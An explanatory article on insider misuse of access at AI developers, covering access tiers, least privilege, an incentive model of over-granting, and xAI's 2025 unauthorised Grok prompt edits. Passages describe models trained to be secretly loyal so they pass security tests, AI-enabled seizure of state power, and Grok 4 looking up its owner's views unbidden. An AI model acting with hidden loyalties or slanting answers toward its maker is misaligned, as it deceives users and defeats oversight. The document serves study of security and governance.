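# Insider misuse of access at AI developers, and how access is granted and reviewed

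## What access staff hold at an AI developer and how they get it

Insider misuse of access at an AI developer occurs when an employee, contractor or executive misuses or mishandles access the developer gave them. On 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI took nearly two days to explain the episode and conceded that the change had bypassed its code review.

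Unlike an outside attacker, an insider starts with access that someone at the company granted. An access grant is a decision that lets a named person, role or program use a system, file or model. How much damage an insider can do therefore depends a good deal on routine decisions about what the grant covered and whether anyone revoked it when the work ended.

### The kinds of access

Staff can do harm most quickly through access to the live product. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it, so one edit can change the model's answers to everyone without retraining. Live settings determine which version of a model answers, which misuse filters run and which customers may use it. Deployment permission is the authority to change the system prompt or any of these settings. An engineer can usually undo the misuse by restoring the old text,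 but can't take back what users have already read.

Staff can have different levels of access to a developer's models. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask developers to count separately the staff with access to inference (sending prompts and reading the answers), fine-tuning (further training that alters a model's behaviour) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone with inference access can use the model's skills for a cyberattack or a weapons project. Someone with fine-tuning access can also train the model to stop refusing requests or to develop an unwanted habit. Someone who copies the weights has a version of the model that the developer can't monitor or shut off. The count includes the weights of retired models, which may still be highly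 capable.

Developers also keep versions of their models without misuse filters, which they call helpful-only models. Testers use them because they can't measure how much a model knows about viruses if it declines to answer. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview in a trial of this kind. A safeguard exemption has a similar effect. The developer leaves the model unchanged but switches off some of the filters around it for certain people. If the model is also unreleased, those people can use a system stronger than any available to the public, and no filter will block their questions.

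Staff with read access to training code and research notes can take methods to a competitor, while staff with write access can poison the data or the evaluations that shape the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that such poisoning could do damage that compounds over time and escapes detection.

User records include customers' conversations, files and account details, and an employee who can open them can expose a customer's private life. Colleagues' mailboxes hold legal advice and personnel disputes. They also often receive password-reset messages for other systems, so an employee who can open a colleague's mailbox may be able to take over that colleague's accounts. The power to grant access includes all these other kinds of access, because whoever holds it can grant any of them.

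Outsiders mostly do not know how many people hold each kind of access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are and what tiers of access exist. Delaney and colleagues would send the material on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of access rules and monitoring could guide a malicious insider. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a monitoring system, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of people with access.

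### Least privilege, roles and separate duties

Least privilege is an old principle in security engineering that addresses how much access one person should hold. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published an earlier list of design principles in 1974, based on his experience with Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once.

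The two men's main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer suspects to examine when something goes wrong. The "job" in their definition is best read as the current task. At any given time, a researcher needs only some of the access that researchers use, and any access beyond what their current work requires is excess.

Large companies usually grant permissions in groups rather than one at a time. Under role-based access, an administrator (a person who can give, change or remove other people's access) attaches permissions to a role such as "evaluation researcher" and then assigns people to roles. Each person has all the permissions attached to every role they hold. This makes thousands of access decisions manageable, but it also gives people some permissions they don't need. If a role carries forty permissions and an experiment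 needs three, the person running the experiment gets thirty-seven extra. Narrower roles reduce this excess, but administrators then have more roles to name, maintain and understand.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process between people so that no one controls it from end to end. Without that division, a person could do serious harm alone even if they needed every permission they held. For example, the engineer who writes a change to a system prompt cannot also approve it. A company can enforce this by never letting one person hold both roles, or by letting people hold both but barring them from approving their own work, which suits a small team better. A common form of separation of duties is two-person approval, which requires a second person's consent before anyone can carry out a sensitive action. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related principle for mechanisms, that a lock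 needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because a single deception or breach of trust will not open it if different people hold the keys.

### The life of one grant

In a hypothetical case, a researcher on an evaluation team wants three weeks of access to an unfiltered version of an unreleased model to test how much it knows about dangerous viruses.

A staff member who needs access to a model first submits a request, and at this point she alone decides its scope. She may not know which role gives access to the model, so it is easiest to request whatever broad role a colleague has. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a service the company built, called AccessManager, to reduce reliance on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles". Staff search for the resource they want, and GPT-4 suggests roles that would give them access. A person checks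 the suggestion because GPT-4 may propose the wrong role.

Approval commonly involves two people who know different things. A researcher's manager can confirm that her experiment is real, while the model's owner can judge whether anyone should have access to this version for that purpose. OpenAI's policy requires approval from several parties for some roles. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access. Such a rule is meant to discourage abuse by leaving room for human judgement about whether the access is needed.

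The approver also decides, sometimes without noticing, whether the access is time-limited and ends automatically after the three weeks, or standing and lasts until someone removes it. AccessManager issues time-bound grants, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. If the experiment overruns, she will still ask for an extension, and the approver, having already said yes once, has little reason to review the case from scratch.

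An administrator, or a program that the administrator configured, sets up access by adding the person to the role and perhaps issuing a key. A setting can grant more access than any approver intended. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. A flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had that access and that outside vendors had vetted them. Apparently, no one had decided that these people needed an exemption from the filters. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

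During use, the researcher again makes the decisions. She can save the model's answers, paste her key into a script, lend the key to a colleague or let an AI agent work under her login. Logs may record some of this, but the people who approved the grant do not normally watch it. Any copy of the key can continue to give access after the grant has ended.

Then the experiment finishes and she moves to a product team. Her new manager knows what access she needs to start but has no particular reason to ask what she already has, and her old manager is busy with other things. Unless the move itself prompts an administrator to remove her old access role, she keeps it when she gets the new one. She then has access she no longer needs, although nobody has broken a rule.

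Access reviews, in which a manager or system owner periodically confirms or removes each grant, should catch access that an employee no longer needs after an experiment. But the reviewer may see only the employee's name and the name of a role, months after the experiment, and may not know what the role gives access to. If the reviewer confirms the old grant anyway, it then has a recent approval on record.

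How an administrator removes access depends on the form in which it was granted. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish systems in which each protected object has a list of authorised users from systems in which each user holds tickets, which are unforgeable strings of bits that give access to particular objects. An administrator can end a list-based grant by removing a name from the list. An API key, the string of characters that a program presents in order to use a model, is much more like a ticket. Anyone who has the key can use it, so the administrator has to know that it exists and cancel the key itself. Administrators have no equivalent way to revoke copied weights. Removing a researcher from the role that gave her access stops her from making another copy but doesn't affect any copy she has already made.

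### Malice, good intentions and carelessness

Insider misuse can be malicious, well-meaning or careless. A malicious insider intends to do harm or to profit at someone else's expense. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary among the motives. A well-meaning insider knowingly breaks a rule to get legitimate work done, for instance by lending a key so that a colleague's run does not stall over a weekend. A careless insider does not notice that there is a rule, or that their access is still active. Anthropic was addressing carelessness when it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally" running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

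An insider's motive is often unclear from their conduct alone. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, The Next Web reported. They took no weights and reached no customer data. Exploiting a flaw is deliberate, which rules out carelessness, but they could have been acting out of curiosity or starting on more serious misuse.

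The right remedy depends on why someone misuses access. Fear of discovery may deter a thief, and faster approval removes the excuse for lending keys. Neither does much for an employee who does not realise which version of a model they are running. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report violations of security rules even when no one has established malicious intent. That seems right, because access that should have been removed is equally useful to a spy and to a colleague in a hurry.

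### Why administrators are a special case

Least privilege constrains administrators less than other staff because their job requires them to control other people's access, and a person who can assign a role to others can often assign it to themselves. Some administrators also run the systems that keep the logs. Their legitimate work, such as resetting passwords or changing roles at night during an outage, can look much like misuse in the logs.

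Saltzer and Schroeder describe hierarchical control, in which a further authorization governs the record of each authorization, forming a tree. Someone must hold the position at the top, though a company can make two people share it or send the logs to a team that the administrators do not control. Administrators also take orders, so when an executive asks for access to a colleague's mailbox, any refusal has to come from a subordinate.

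### What sets AI developers apart

Banks and ordinary software firms face all of this, but AI developers also have research staff whose needs are hard to state in advance. While a payroll clerk opens the same few systems every month, a researcher investigating why a training run failed may need the data, the code, the logs and several saved versions of the model, and cannot say beforehand which of them will matter. According to Maginative, OpenAI's security design includes a flexible approach that leaves room for rapid iteration as research needs change.

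Tighter rules slow research. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that higher security standards for the environments in which it trains and tests models had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those standards were a defence against its own models' growing hacking skills, and staff permissions are only part of that defence, but the delays affect the researchers who work in those environments.

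Staff also get access to the strongest models before anyone else. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its release, according to Delaney and colleagues, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Some models may never be released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has no plans to release it and has not put it through the full set of pre-release tests. Plain inference access can therefore give staff a stronger model than any customer can buy, and they may have it while the developer still knows fairly little about what the model can do.

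Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training, which accounts for much of the money spent on the model. OpenAI describes weights as "sequences of numbers", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, and a person can copy them like any other data. The thief still needs expensive hardware to run a large model, and lacks the people and the code to build its successor, but has a complete copy of the current model and can fine-tune its safety measures away. In its risk report of February 2026, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved so far.

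## Why access grows beyond need: the theoretical arguments

An AI developer can lose a great deal if someone misuses access. The usual explanation in economics for why it would still give staff more than they need is that the person who approves a request bears little of that loss. Herath and Rao (2010), in *Control mechanisms in information security*, treat employees' security behaviour as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another that has different interests and that it cannot watch all the time. The economist Hal Varian argued more broadly, according to a summary on the University of Cambridge's *Economics and Security Resource Page*, that problems ranging from bank fraud to attacks that flood a website with traffic arise when the wrong parties have the incentive to avoid abuse.

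### A model of one decision

Suppose that one administrator decides whether to grant a request. Refusing has an immediate cost to the administrator, c, which might include an argument with the researcher, a complaint from the researcher's manager and blame for a late project. Granting creates a yearly chance p that the holder misuses the access, which would cause the company a loss L. The administrator bears only a share s of that loss, perhaps through a missed bonus or dismissal. An administrator who considers only their own costs grants the request when

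s × p × L < c

Suppose p is 0.0005 (one in 2,000), L is $50 million, c is $2,000 and s is 1%. The company's expected loss from the grant is 0.0005 × $50 million, or $25,000 a year. The administrator's share is $250, less than the $2,000 that refusing would cost, so the administrator grants the request. If refusing would also have cost the company $2,000, the company accepts $25,000 of expected loss to save $2,000.

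With these figures, the administrator gains from refusing a request only if the yearly chance of misuse is above 0.4%, but the company gains if it is above 0.004%. Between these thresholds, the administrator approves requests that the company would be better off refusing. The thresholds differ by a factor of 1/s, which here is 100.

The share s is small mainly because an employee has only so much to lose. If dismissal would cost the administrator $500,000, that is 1% of a $50 million loss. If the request is instead for model weights worth $5 billion, the company's expected loss rises to $2.5 million a year, but the administrator's expected cost stays at $250 because they still have only $500,000 to lose. In the model, administrators are therefore no more careful with the weights than with something worth a hundredth as much. Real administrators are presumably more careful, out of conscience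 or professional pride, which the model leaves out.

The same reasoning explains why grants are often broad. Schneier, in *Real-World Access Control*, compares access to a filing cabinet, where it is much easier to give someone the whole cabinet than to pick out the files they need. In a 2007 case he describes, an employee of Britain's tax authority had to send auditors a couple of thousand sample records. The employee instead copied the entire database of 25 million people onto discs because that was easier, and the discs got lost in the post. Selecting the records would have taken the employee time, while almost all the harm from losing the rest fell on other people.

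Removing access also creates work and risk for the administrator, who has to find out whether anyone still uses the grant and takes the blame if a program stops working. Staff complain about lacking access but rarely about having too much. Standing access makes this worse because approving it spares the administrator the trouble of refusing once, while the risk recurs every year. Over five years, the company's expected loss from the illustrative grant is $125,000, of which even an administrator who stayed in the job throughout would bear only $1,250. Access can therefore pile up even if every grant was reasonable when someone approved it.

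This prediction fits a 2008 study of an investment bank, described in the Tuck School of Business's *A Longer Leash*. The study found that 50 to 90 percent of employees had more data access than they should have. Schneier applies the same range to large organisations in general, but a study of one bank can't support that generalisation.

### From one grant to a thousand

A risk of one in 2,000 per grant becomes substantial when a large developer makes many such grants. If 1,000 people each hold a grant like the one above, and their chances of misuse are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000, or about 39%. The expected loss across all the grants is $25 million a year. Although no individual administrator had reason to refuse any request, refusing all 1,000 would have cost the administrators only $2 million in total.

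The 39% figure assumes that misuses are independent, which is doubtful. Layoffs, a bitter internal dispute or a rival's recruitment drive can raise the risk across a whole company at once. Suppose p is 0.0001 in nine years out of ten and 0.0041 in the tenth, which still averages 0.0005. The chance of at least one misuse is then about 10% in an ordinary year and 98% in the bad one, which averages about 18%. The expected number of misuses is unchanged, but more of them fall in the bad year. A developer that has had several quiet years may therefore conclude that its access rules work when it has not yet had a bad year.

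The risk of granting a permission also depends on what other permissions the person holds. Someone who can both copy model weights and edit the logs can do more damage than two people who each hold one of those permissions, because the theft may go unnoticed. Adding up the expected loss from each grant separately leaves out this added risk. The administrator who approves the second permission may not know about the first.

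It is no safer to assume that p is fixed. *Managing Cybersecurity* (Momot, Salikhov and Stupak, 2022) models a company that first decides how much data each employee can reach and how much to spend on protection. An attacker then observes those choices and either targets the most exposed employee or picks one at random. If the attacker picks at random, extra access raises the loss from a successful attack but not the chance that a given employee is the target. If the attacker looks for the most exposed employee, extra access can raise both. A foreign intelligence service deciding whom to bribe at an AI developer would presumably choose carefully, so p is likely to be highest for the people with the most access.

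No one knows p with much confidence either. If a company with 1,000 independent grants sees no misuse in a year, p could still be as high as 0.3%, since even at that rate a year without misuse would occur about one time in twenty. At 0.3%, the expected loss per grant would be $150,000 a year rather than $25,000. Some misuse may also have gone undetected. The model is therefore a poor way to calculate what a developer should spend on security. Its conclusion about incentives is more reliable, because a small s makes administrators too willing to grant access for a wide range of values of p and L.

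The loss L raises a similar problem, because much of it may fall on people outside the company. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the developer bears only part of the loss. Its position towards the public is then like the administrator's towards the developer, and it may rationally choose rules that are too loose. *Economics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, argues that attempts to make large complex systems safer usually fail unless people understand the perverse incentives that arise when such systems have many owners.

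### The case against strict rules

So far, a refusal has cost the company only $2,000. Suppose instead that it holds up a training run and costs $40,000. The company should then grant the request and accept the $25,000 expected loss from misuse. Now suppose the decider is a security officer who would answer for half of any loss but bears only $2,000 of the cost of delay. The officer's share of the expected loss is $12,500, so the officer refuses. Raising s alone can therefore make an administrator who grants too much access grant too little. To get decisions right, a company has to make the decider bear the same share of the cost of delay as of the loss from misuse.

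Refusing access also fails to remove the risk if staff find another way to do the work. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* collects accounts of such workarounds from people in finance, health care and other industries. At one oil refinery, the control room required a password, which someone had written on the door because anyone might need to get in during a fire. A medical worker pasted images into PowerPoint and emailed them to an outside colleague for a second opinion because the approved software offered no efficient way to do it. One company installed sensors to log people out when they left their computers, and staff defeated them with Styrofoam cups. The head of information security at a large American corporation reportedly began each day by working out how to get around policies that his own group had written.

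These anecdotes are mostly anonymous, and Sinclair and Smith acknowledge that solid data is hard to get because admitting to a breach can have repercussions. But the anecdotes describe a mechanism that the simple model leaves out. Someone who lends a colleague a password gives them access to everything it opens, and the company cannot easily revoke or audit that access because it never granted it. Suppose that 30% of refused staff borrow a login, and that the annual chance of misuse is 0.002 through a borrowed login, four times the 0.0005 through a proper grant. The average annual chance of misuse after a refusal is then 0.0006, slightly higher than if the company had granted the request. The 30% and the fourfold difference are invented, but the example shows that refusing access can make a company less safe.

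Sinclair and Smith also question whether a correct policy exists for administrators to apply. Least privilege assumes that someone can work out what access each job requires, set it up correctly and keep it correct as jobs change. One organisation told them that its users could not identify which of their privileges were essential to their work. Schneier reports that a business group of 3,000 people made 1,000 role changes in three months. A fixed list of permissions probably suits researchers at an AI developer even less well, because their needs are hard to predict.

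Some critics would give up central control over much ordinary information. Schneier (2009), in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, quotes a proposal to model file sharing on free markets, on the grounds that people either learn to get around central restrictions or abandon the system. He offers Wikipedia as the ultimate example, because everyone has access to everything and audit mechanisms limit abuse. The comparison holds for an internal handbook, where an editor can reverse a bad change, but not for model weights, because no one can undo the copying of them.

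### Letting staff raise their own access

Escalation is a middle option between advance approval and open access. Staff start with a basic level of access and raise it themselves when they need to, and auditors later check whether they had good reason. Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, built a game-theoretic model of this arrangement, in which the company sets the rules and employees respond in their own interest. They found that escalation combined with audits and incentives can control both excess and insufficient access while keeping the company flexible. Sinclair and Smith describe a similar principle, including a version hospitals call "break-glass", in which the user acknowledges that raising their access is significant and that someone will audit it. Emergency access applies the same idea to urgent cases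 only.

A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose misuse would gain an employee b, auditors would catch it with probability a, and the penalty would be F. A self-interested employee refrains when a × F is greater than b. If looking up a celebrity's records is worth $5,000 to an employee and dismissal would cost them $100,000, auditors need to catch only a little more than one misuse in twenty to deter it. But if a rival offers $5 million for model weights, the threat of dismissal would not deter the employee even if detection were certain. The prospect of prison raises the penalty, but not for someone who has already left the country.

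Escalation must also cost less than advance approval. Suppose advance approval costs $2,000 in delay, while under escalation auditors check one case in ten at $500 each, or $50 on average. If escalation adds 0.0001 to the chance of misuse and the possible loss is $1 million, the extra expected loss is $100. Escalation then costs $150 in total and is the better choice. If the possible loss is $50 million, the extra expected loss is $5,000 and advance approval is cheaper. Zhao and Johnson likewise caution against using escalation for a company's most sensitive information, according to Tuck School of Business.

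Heavy penalties can deter honest employees when auditors make mistakes. If auditors check 10% of escalations and wrongly fault 5% of the honest ones they check, a $100,000 penalty gives each honest escalation an expected cost of $500. An employee who would gain less than that from finishing the job sooner will leave it unfinished rather than escalate, and the company will again have staff with too little access. This is why Johnson's version pairs penalties with rewards for compliance, and why small penalties can work better for small breaches. Schneier notes that Intel issued "speeding tickets" to violators and argues that a good system tolerates some violations by people acting in good faith. Intel's wider policy moved in the same direction. *The Evolution of Information Governance at Intel* (Tallon, Short and Harkins, 2013) describes a shift over about a decade from restricting access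 to key information towards an approach the company called "Protect-to-Enable".

In *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett surveyed people using hypothetical scenarios and found that making them identifiable and aware of logging and audits substantially reduced their stated intention to break access rules. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than conduct at work, and a determined insider will adapt to whatever auditors usually check. Because traditional audits do not easily catch people who misuse data strategically, the dissertation *Game Theoretic Approaches for Intelligent Auditing* proposes randomising which types of alert auditors examine first.

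Sinclair and Smith offer no model of when escalation is worthwhile, and they leave open how to balance getting work done against limiting insider attacks. At an AI developer, the answer probably differs by type of access. Escalation works well for an engineer who needs to read unfamiliar logs to find a fault, because there will be a record of what the engineer opened and the harm from a mistaken escalation is usually small. It works poorly for changes to a live system prompt, because millions of people may read the model's answers before an auditor sees the edit. It offers almost no protection against someone copying weights.

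### Leaders who can authorise themselves

All of these arrangements assume that the person asking for access and the person judging the request are different people. When a chief executive can approve their own request, or order an administrator to approve it, the person deciding doesn't have to estimate the chance of misuse, because they know what they intend to do. Refusing would mean giving up their own plan. A founder who owns much of the company bears a large share of its losses, which deters misuse that would hurt the company, but not misuse that benefits the founder at the expense of customers or the public.

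Least privilege limits people's access to what their tasks require, so it gives no protection against a leader who can define their own task. If an executive decides that their job includes running an unreleased model with no safeguards, the access matches the job and breaks no rule. Sinclair and Smith make a related conjecture about ordinary staff, that no access control mechanism alone can stop trusted people from misusing privileges they need for their work.

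Technical restrictions on an administrator can fail in a similar way. *Access Controls*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Anderson's textbook, describes an arrangement meant to stop Sam, a system administrator, from altering a company's accounts directly, but he can still replace the accounts program with one he wrote himself. Likewise, an executive who cannot edit a record may be able to replace the person who controls it. Audits deter a leader only if the leader cannot choose the auditor, suppress the report or waive the penalty.

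*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes this argument to its extreme. Its starting point is that anyone trying to seize a country has needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that need. A few leaders of an AI project, or senior officials overseeing it, might have exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use those systems to build up power until they could take control of the state. Leaders might also train models to be secretly loyal to them, so that the models passed security tests and acted on that loyalty only after a military had deployed them.

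One objection is that the argument assumes AI far more capable than the more familiar kinds of misuse require. Being able to hack and persuade does not by itself give a group control of an army, and even a group with a brilliant AI strategist would still depend on electricity, chips and people willing to obey it. This objection is strong against the idea of a sudden takeover by a few executives using a chatbot. It is weaker against the slower route, in which governments gradually hand military and administrative work to AI systems and the people who control those systems gain power with each step.

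Competition is another reason for doubt. If several developers have similar models, none has exclusive access for long, and governments can use a rival's model to defend themselves. This protection is weaker when one developer has a larger lead. Staff already use some models weeks or months before the public does, and if AI systems come to do most AI research, the leading developer might pull further ahead. It could also need fewer human researchers, which would leave fewer people who could notice a secret project or refuse to help with it.

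No such coup has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any precaution, so the granting model is of little use here. The argument is more convincing as a reason to ask who can refuse a leader's request than as a forecast. That question also matters for much smaller abuses, such as an executive reading an employee's private conversations with a model.

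Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access to frontier systems with multiple stakeholders so that no small group holds those capabilities alone. This conflicts somewhat with least privilege, because in the granting model each additional holder adds a chance of misuse. A developer can ease the conflict by giving more people the power to inspect or block a system's use without letting more people use it alone. Under two-person approval, for example, a leader would need the consent of someone whose job and pay the leader does not control. Outside inspectors could read the logs without being able to run the model.

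## Unreviewed prompt changes and leaked keys at xAI

xAI has admitted that Grok's live instructions changed without approval twice in 2025, in February and in May. Both changes affected what the chatbot told the public about subjects close to Elon Musk, who owns the company, and critics suspected that he had ordered them.

### The February change

Shortly after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, people on X found a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let users see. The line read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the change (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

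Babuschkin said that the employee, who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation because they thought it would help. He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that the system was working as it should. Outsiders did catch the edit, but only after one employee had been able to change the live prompt alone. Babuschkin did not name the employee or, in his posts as Nolan quoted them, say when the edit was made, so all that is known about its duration is that it lasted "briefly".

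Removing the line did not bring back Grok's earlier answers, which had named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named them, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The article suggests xAI may have used other methods, such as fine-tuning. An ordinary model update or different search results might also explain the shift. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about these other controls, which a published prompt would not reveal.

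### The May change

The second edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. In a statement partly reproduced in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI attributed the replies about "white genocide" to an edit that made Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic". Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, was the first to document the replies, and CNBC reproduced them. One user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a picture of a dog. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the episode lasted several hours, and the replies had apparently stopped by Thursday.

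xAI also wrote that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In February, by contrast, Babuschkin had described an employee who failed to ask. A circumvented review could mean that an engineer approved their own edit, that an administrator used an override, or that someone typed the text into a settings panel that the review never covered. Each of these needs a different fix. xAI gave no names and no technical detail on what had changed or how it had slipped through, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Nor did it disclose what happened to the staff involved.

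The missing text would help show what the editor was trying to do. The editor may have meant the instruction only for questions about South Africa, in which case it affected other replies by mistake, or may have meant Grok to raise the subject everywhere. Grok produced its own version of the instruction, which required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and reflect it even in unrelated replies. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* warns that Grok is not a reliable source, since language models often make things up. Grok's version fits what it did, but the model could have invented it to explain its strange replies.

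Outsiders also cannot tell how far the edit's effects spread. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI blamed this on the same edit, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified whether the edit and the Holocaust response were connected.

### The promised remedies and the July replies

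xAI made three promises after the May episode. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) pointed out that no regulation obliged xAI to follow through.

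Less than two months after xAI made these promises, on 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. xAI traced this to an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, in code that ran before the bot and helped assemble its instructions. The update added instructions that xAI had retired. It was active for 16 hours, according to the company's apology, quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

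xAI did not call this change unauthorised. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of the House of Representatives in August that it was an "unintended update" and "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. The likeliest reading is that someone with the proper permission released a code update without realising that it would revive the old instructions. If so, xAI authorised the update but did not intend its effect. Neither xAI's public account nor Lim's letter, as reported, identifies who approved it.

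A rule against unreviewed prompt edits can miss a change like this. Reviewers who look only at the file that holds the prompt will find no change, because nobody edited that file. To catch the July change before release, xAI would have had to compare the full text reaching the model with the text that reviewers had approved.

xAI had, however, edited the prompt itself over the holiday weekend before that update. Musk announced on 4 July that the company had "improved @Grok significantly". PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that xAI then updated the public prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This edit appeared in the open and by every sign was authorised.

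xAI blamed the retired instructions for the antisemitic replies, not the weekend edit. A copy of its account on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, describes experiments in which engineers removed instructions to see which ones mattered. They singled out lines that encouraged Grok to match the tone of a post and to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The timing supports xAI, since the worst replies came after the Monday night update. But the company also took the permission for politically incorrect claims out of Grok 3's prompt afterwards, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, while a similar permission stayed in the prompt of the newer Grok 4. That may have been a precaution. It does leave open whether the authorised edit made things worse.

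Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 p.m., according to *Groks instructies*. Even if they first noticed at noon, they took more than three hours to switch it off. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. When a bot posts that fast, a monitoring team is of limited use unless someone on shift can turn it off without waiting to find the cause.

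In the same letter, a group of senators and House members asked xAI what checks it had enacted after May and whether the July update had followed a different process from earlier ones. Lim's August letter, a reply to another group of lawmakers, mentioned additional testing before release but, as Jewish Insider described it, did not explain the checks promised in May. xAI may well have added them, but outsiders have only the company's word for it.

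xAI published its prompts on GitHub, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, searched the repository's history for the line about offending people and did not find it. The absence may be innocent, because xAI could have removed the line before it began publishing in May. Even so, on 8 July the public could not see the instructions that Grok was following. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and proposed updating it automatically whenever xAI released a new prompt.

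xAI did use the repository to explain some later fixes. In mid-July it published a new line requiring Grok to form its own analysis and not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, Willison (2025) reported. Updates then became rarer. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from autumn 2025 gives 2 September as the date of the last change to the prompts. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page in an automatic index of software projects, put the latest change six months earlier and marked the repository's responsiveness as "inactive". Such an index can be wrong. If it is right, either xAI left Grok's prompts alone for half a year, which is unlikely for a live product, or it stopped publishing the changes.

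### What "unauthorized" could mean

The main reason to suspect Musk was behind the May edit is its subject. He is a leading promoter of the "white genocide" claim and shared a documentary supporting it while Grok was producing the replies, according to Futurism. Another reason is that the February edit had shielded him from criticism. VentureBeat said it was unclear whether the May edit was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's statement or a failed experiment.

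The subject does little to show which explanation is right. An owner pushing his own views might choose it, but so might an employee hoping to please or embarrass him. Platformer notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, which suggests that he did not control all its answers. Those contradictions could also have given him a reason to want the answers changed.

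Grok can also lean towards Musk without anyone telling it to. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 searched for his opinions before answering some political questions, although its official prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what its maker had said. Biased answers alone are therefore weak evidence that anyone ordered the bias. This caution applies to the softened answers after February, but less to the May edit, which xAI has admitted.

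The word "unauthorized" also leaves the question open. It could describe an edit by someone who had no permission to change the prompt, or by someone who had permission to deploy changes but skipped the review. It could even describe an edit Musk had asked for, if the employee who made it bypassed the formal process. And if leaders can authorise their own changes, an edit could follow every rule and still be the kind that critics fear.

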